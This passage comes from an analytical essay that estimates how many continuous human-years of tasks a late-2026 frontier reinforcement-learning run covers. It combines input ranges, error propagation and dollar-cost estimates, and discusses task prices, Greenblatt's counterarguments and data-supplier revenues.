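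years = target compute × human time per task / (epochs × group size × tokens per rollout × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token)

The last term usually lies between 8 and 12, too narrow a range to matter much here. The other six could each be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### A range for each input

The ranges below are judgements about a frontier run in late 2026. Each should contain the true value about nine times out of ten.

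| Input | Low | Middle | High | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 16 | 50 | 160 | 0.3 |
| Epochs | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Tokens per rollout | 33,000 | 150,000 | 680,000 | 0.4 |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 160 billion | 500 billion | 0.3 |
| Human minutes per task | 13 | 60 | 270 | 0.4 |
| Target compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 0.4 |

The spread is the standard deviation in powers of ten. With a spread of 0.3, the true value is within a factor of 2 of the middle estimate about two-thirds of the time, and within a factor of 3.1 nine times out of ten. With a spread of 0.4, those factors are 2.5 and 4.5.

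For group size, the low end is DeepSeek's 16, and the high end is a little above 128, the number of rollouts in which some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted to see at least one success. Developers may also change the group size as their budgets grow. *IsoCompute Playbook* tests this directly, using about 120,000 hours on H200 chips to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It splits the total number of rollouts into three factors (problems per batch, group size and number of updates) and tries group sizes from 8 to 2,048.

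Most of the experiments used two sets of maths problems. On 6,000 easy problems, which the model already solved 30% to 60% of the time, small groups improved the model fastest at first but soon stopped helping. The best group size grew with the budget until it levelled off at 512. On 5,000 hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best size levelled off sooner, and groups of 512 gave a worse final result. Large groups used much of the compute on problems the model never solved, while smaller groups allowed more updates on problems it was starting to solve.

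Frontier tasks probably resemble both sets at different times. One person told Barber and Denain that a developer might start with some tasks the model never solves and discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

When the set of problems and the number of rollouts are both fixed, a larger group means fewer epochs. With 6,000 problems and 6.1 million rollouts, for example, the model attempts each problem 1,024 times, whether in two epochs with groups of 512 or in 128 epochs with groups of 8. Task-time is the same in both cases. Putting 512 into the formula without reducing the number of epochs would wrongly cut the number of years 32-fold compared with DeepSeek's group size of 16. The conversion to years depends on how many attempts each task gets in total, while most of the results in *IsoCompute Playbook* concern how to arrange those attempts.

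One comparison in the study is relevant to the total. When the researchers cut the easy set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 made the model worse on new problems because it had overfitted to those 500. Extra attempts stop helping sooner when there are fewer problems, so a developer with a growing budget eventually needs more tasks too. However, the study covers small models and short maths problems, and gives no number that a forecaster could apply to a frontier run.

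The range for epochs starts at 1, because a task has to appear at least once to count. R1-Zero made either 1.6 or about 4 passes through its questions, depending on which of DeepSeek's figures is right. Erdil and colleagues assume each task is used five times, but across both research and production runs. For a company's whole RL budget, including experiments, the repeats in those experiments count too, and the true number could be well above 9.

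### Growth in tokens per rollout

Rollout length has changed more than any other input. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year. They applied this rate to the 100,000 tokens they were seeing in new RL tasks in August 2025, which gives 500,000 by August 2026. The same rate would give about 850,000 by December 2026.

More recent evidence is mixed. In its article on the inference cost burden, Epoch AI compares how many output tokens two OpenAI models needed to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million for the whole test at its high reasoning setting. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting, roughly a ninth as many.

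Transcripts can grow longer even as models become more concise, because developers replace tasks that models have mastered with longer ones. The average length for a run also depends on the mix of tasks, so a run with many short maths problems will have a much lower average than one made up of large software projects.

The reasoning setting can change even a single model's output length by more than a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that extended thinking increased the output of Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10- to 20-fold on its benchmarks. A middle value of 150,000 tokens allows for some growth since August 2025 but not for the full fivefold trend. The high end of the range includes 500,000 tokens.

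There is less evidence for the remaining inputs. DeepSeek's V4 has 49 billion active parameters and Moonshot's K3 has 104 billion, but developers don't publish this figure for the leading closed models. The high end of the range, 500 billion parameters, is the size a developer might reach by dividing a frontier budget evenly between a larger model and more text.

Human time per task depends on who does the task and what kinds of task the run includes. METR's contractors took about ten times as long as the maintainers of the same code, so a spread of 0.4 for human time may be too narrow. The range for target compute is close to the plausible range for a current flagship model's pretraining, 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

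### How the errors combine

With the middle values, the model attempts each task 150 times and writes 22.5 million tokens in total. At 8 operations per parameter per token, each task takes 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The budget of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP then covers about 21 million one-hour tasks, or 2,400 years of continuous work.

The total would be off by a factor of about 2,800, in either direction, only if all six guesses were at their extremes and pushed it the same way. Usually some of the errors cancel. For instance, a forecaster who guesses too large a group might also guess too small a model.

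Logarithms make the combined error easy to calculate, because they turn multiplication into addition. If the errors are independent, the variance of the sum (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the separate variances. This holds whether an input multiplies or divides the result, since a factor-of-two error changes the answer twofold in either case. With three spreads of 0.3 and three of 0.4:

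- variance = 3 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.4² = 0.75
- standard deviation = √0.75 ≈ 0.866 powers of ten
- 90% range = 1.645 × 0.866 ≈ 1.42 powers of ten, or about 27 times either way

In a normal distribution, 90% of values fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The resulting range is about 90 to 63,000 years. Barnett and colleagues' figure of 10,000 years is well inside that range, and so is 1,000.

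If all six spreads were 0.3, the range would be a factor of 16 either way, and if they were all 0.4, it would be a factor of 41. Knowing the target compute exactly would narrow the range only from a factor of 27 to 18, and knowing the group size exactly would narrow it only to 22.

### Inputs that move together

The inputs aren't really independent. A task that takes a person longer usually takes the model more tokens, and human time multiplies the number of years while tokens divide it. If a forecaster guesses too high on both, much of the error cancels. For two inputs a and b that affect the result in opposite directions, the combined variance is

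σₐ² + σ_b² − 2ρσₐσ_b

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With spreads of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.8, tokens and human time together contribute 0.064, compared with 0.32 if they were independent. This fits the available data on tokens per human-minute. The estimates are 800 to 1,600 for maths and 1,900 to 3,800 for software, although the software tasks take people more than ten times as long.

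A larger budget usually goes with a larger model. If model size grows with the square root of pretraining compute, some of the uncertainty about the budget also cancels.

Other correlations can widen the range. A developer that is short of tasks may make more attempts per presentation and also repeat the tasks for more epochs, and both changes reduce the number of human years. The errors could also offset each other, because a developer with a fixed total number of attempts must run fewer epochs if it makes more attempts per presentation.

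| Assumption | Variance | 90% range, either way |
|---|---|---|
| All six inputs independent | 0.75 | 27 times |
| Longer tasks take more tokens (correlation 0.8) | 0.49 | 14 times |
| The same, and larger budgets mean larger models | 0.33 | 9 times |
| Independent, except that scarce tasks raise both group size and epochs (correlation 0.5) | 0.84 | 32 times |

Once the link between task length and tokens is included, the number of attempts per task (group size multiplied by epochs) is the largest source of uncertainty. It accounts for 36% of the variance in the second row, and target compute accounts for 32%. A forecaster can avoid the uncertainty about target compute by asking about a fixed budget, such as 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of attempts then accounts for more than half of the remaining variance. A developer could resolve that uncertainty by publishing its group size and number of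 epochs, as DeepSeek did.

These calculations don't allow for outright mistakes. The compute figure that Barnett and colleagues used was about 60 times too high, or 1.8 powers of ten. If the spread had really been 0.4, the chance of an error that large would have been less than one in 100,000. The error probably came from a misread batch size, which a forecaster can't detect by widening each range a little. The table's factor of 9 is therefore too optimistic. A factor of about 20 either way is a reasonable overall figure, though this still assumes that nobody has made a mistake as large as the one in 2025.

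### A second estimate, from money

Another way to estimate the years is to divide an RL budget in dollars by the cost of training on one task. In Erdil and colleagues' example, a rollout of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50 at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4's output. A task therefore costs $480 per run with their group size of 64, or $120 with DeepSeek's 16.

A budget of $1 billion is convenient because it is roughly what 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining would cost at DeepSeek-V3's efficiency. It also fits Amodei's remark, reported in The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, that companies were working to raise RL spending from around $1 million to hundreds of millions and beyond.

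A budget of $1 billion covers 2.1 million tasks at $480 per task, or 8.3 million at $120. The number of years also depends on how long each task takes a person. A rollout of 500,000 tokens corresponds to 3 hours and 20 minutes of human work at 2,500 tokens per human-minute, the ratio of the middle values above.

| Human time per task | Continuous years at $480 per task | Continuous years at $120 per task |
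|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 | 79 |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | 790 | 3,200 |
| 8 hours | 1,900 | 7,600 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 40,000 | 159,000 |

The second row best fits the length of the rollouts. Its 790 to 3,200 years are close to the 2,400 from the compute calculation and somewhat below Barnett and colleagues' 10,000. Amodei's $1 million would cover a thousandth as much, or about one to three years. The five-minute row combines the rollouts of 2026 with the maths problems of early 2025, so the model would be writing 100,000 tokens for each minute that a person needs.

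The price per token is the weakest part of this calculation. A list price includes profit and the cost of serving customers, but Erdil and colleagues argue that it is the right measure because the developer could have sold the same computing time. By July 2026, some list prices for output had reached $50 per million tokens, according to a chart in PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). At that price, a task would cost $1,600 with 64 rollouts and $400 with 16.

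DeepSeek's costs suggest that $15 per million tokens isn't far off. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, worth about $202,000 at $2 an hour, and generated 21 to 43 billion tokens. That is $5 to $10 per million tokens, including the cost of updating the model. A larger model would cost more per token, while better software and newer chips would lower the cost.

We can also calculate the cost of a rollout from the number of operations it takes. For a model with 160 billion active parameters, 500,000 tokens take 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This would cost about $1 at the efficiency of V3's pretraining and about $12 at R1-Zero's. The $7.50 in Erdil and colleagues' example is between the two.

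The agreement between the two estimates is only modest evidence that they are right, because they share several inputs. The calculation from money uses a price and a budget instead of model size and target compute, but both calculations depend on group size, rollout length and tokens per human-minute. If the true group size were 512, for example, both estimates would be far too high.

### Ten thousand years as a number of tasks

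Ten thousand continuous years is 87.7 million hours. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the year from September 2025. The table compares that sum and the usual prices Barber and Denain heard with the number of tasks that would fill 10,000 years.

| Time per task | Tasks needed | Affordable price with $1 billion | Total at $200 each | Total at $2,000 each |
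|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.05 billion | $0.95 | $210 billion | $2.1 trillion |
| 8 hours | 11 million | $91 | $2.2 billion | $22 billion |
| One working month | 525,000 | $1,900 | $105 million | $1.05 billion |

Longer tasks look far more affordable before counting the cost of making and checking them. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task a model never solves may be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues assume for an expert, paying one person to solve a month-long task costs about $24,000, more than the $20,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees described as rare.

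Having people solve 10,000 years' worth of tasks once would cost about $12.6 billion, however long each task is, because the total hours are the same. Developers can avoid much of this expense by starting from work people have already done, as in replication training. A company can also write one template and generate thousands of variations from it. Each variation counts fully towards task-time, although the thousandth is unlikely to teach a model as much as the first.

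### How much to spend on each task

Erdil and colleagues used their cost calculation to predict what developers would pay for tasks. They see tasks and compute as complements, so skimping on one wastes money spent on the other. If a developer will spend $2,400 on compute for a task over its lifetime, buying a poor task for $100 makes little sense. In August 2025 they argued that spending much less than about $500 per task was already inefficient, and predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

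The $500 figure seems to come from the same calculation with the shorter rollouts of the time. At 100,000 tokens, 64 rollouts and five uses, the compute costs $480. With 16 rollouts, it would cost $120, or $600 with the longer rollouts expected a year later. The correction to R1's group size therefore weakens the argument for expensive tasks, unless other developers use groups of 64.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with the direction of the prediction but thought it overstated spending on the average task by perhaps a factor of ten or more. He estimated that the compute for a hard software task would cost $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader pointed out that the two sides assumed similar numbers of attempts, since 64 rollouts for each of five uses of a task make 320. They differed on the cost of a rollout, which Erdil and colleagues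 put at $7.50.

Greenblatt argued that the cost would be lower because developers also train on many smaller tasks that don't need long reasoning, and because list prices can easily be three times what a developer pays for the computation. He accepted that the gap would be smaller for the hardest software tasks alone.

He also questioned whether spending on tasks would rise to match spending on compute. He expected it to be about a tenth as large, because a company can order more chips from an established industry but can't quickly expand the skilled work of making good tasks. He still thought $1 billion was a plausible budget for a developer. That would buy 10 million tasks at $100 each, which he equated with an hour of a decent software engineer's time, or 100,000 tasks at $10,000 each.

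The main uncertainty is whether tasks and compute have to grow together. If a poor task wastes most of the compute used on it, developers should keep paying for better tasks until tasks cost about as much as compute. If they can't find enough good task-makers at a reasonable price, they will train on cheaper tasks and accept some waste.

### Prices and supply since then

Barber and Denain's interviewees reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, which is less than the few thousand dollars that Erdil and colleagues predicted, but not ten times less. These prices cover only the tasks that developers buy. A developer that also generates many tasks automatically would have a lower average cost per task, so Greenblatt could still be right about the average.

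It is hard to give a single price because contract terms and the cost of the surrounding software vary. Barber and Denain report that exclusive rights to a task or environment cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. They cite a SemiAnalysis figure of about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. One such replica can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, $300,000 would add $1,000 to the cost of each.

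Prices in China are similar, though for a different product. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, a single record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete recording of someone doing a piece of work for around 10,000 yuan ($1,500). Both are examples of work without a grader, so a developer may have to do more before using them for RL.

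The same article reports that Chinese developers have started to calculate the return on the data they buy and to test whether a model improves without it, and that they have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. It also reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found substantial faults in 59.4% of them. If purchased tasks had similar fault rates, much of a run's task-time would go to tasks that teach the model little or reward the wrong answer.

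Revenue figures give some idea of the labour available. Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data and evaluate models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which cites The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from model developers, and roughly two-thirds went to contractors. In June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year.

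At that rate, contractors would receive about $1.3 billion a year. If they earn $100 an hour on average, which is only a guess, they work 13 million hours a year, or about 6,700 working years. If making a task takes as long as doing it, Mercor's contractors would need between six and seven years to make 10,000 continuous years of tasks, doing nothing else. Several large suppliers working together could do it sooner, but much of their work is evaluation and feedback.

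Chinese developers use some of the same suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Nobody has published a separate figure for their spending on RL environments.

All these sums are small next to spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If half of that went to RL, Greenblatt's ratio would imply spending about $2 billion a year on tasks, while equal spending on tasks and RL compute would imply $20 billion. Mercor's annualized revenue from all its customers is a tenth of that $20 billion. The comparison leaves out other suppliers and the tasks that developers make themselves,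 but it fits Greenblatt's expectation better than equal spending.

These prices and budgets also limit how many years of tasks a developer can buy. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion buys 500,000 to 5 million tasks. If each takes a person an hour, that is 57 to 570 continuous years of work, and if each takes eight hours, it is about 460 to 4,600. To reach 10,000 years on that budget, a developer would have to get most of its tasks from cheaper sources, or buy tasks that take people much longer than eight hours without paying much more for them.
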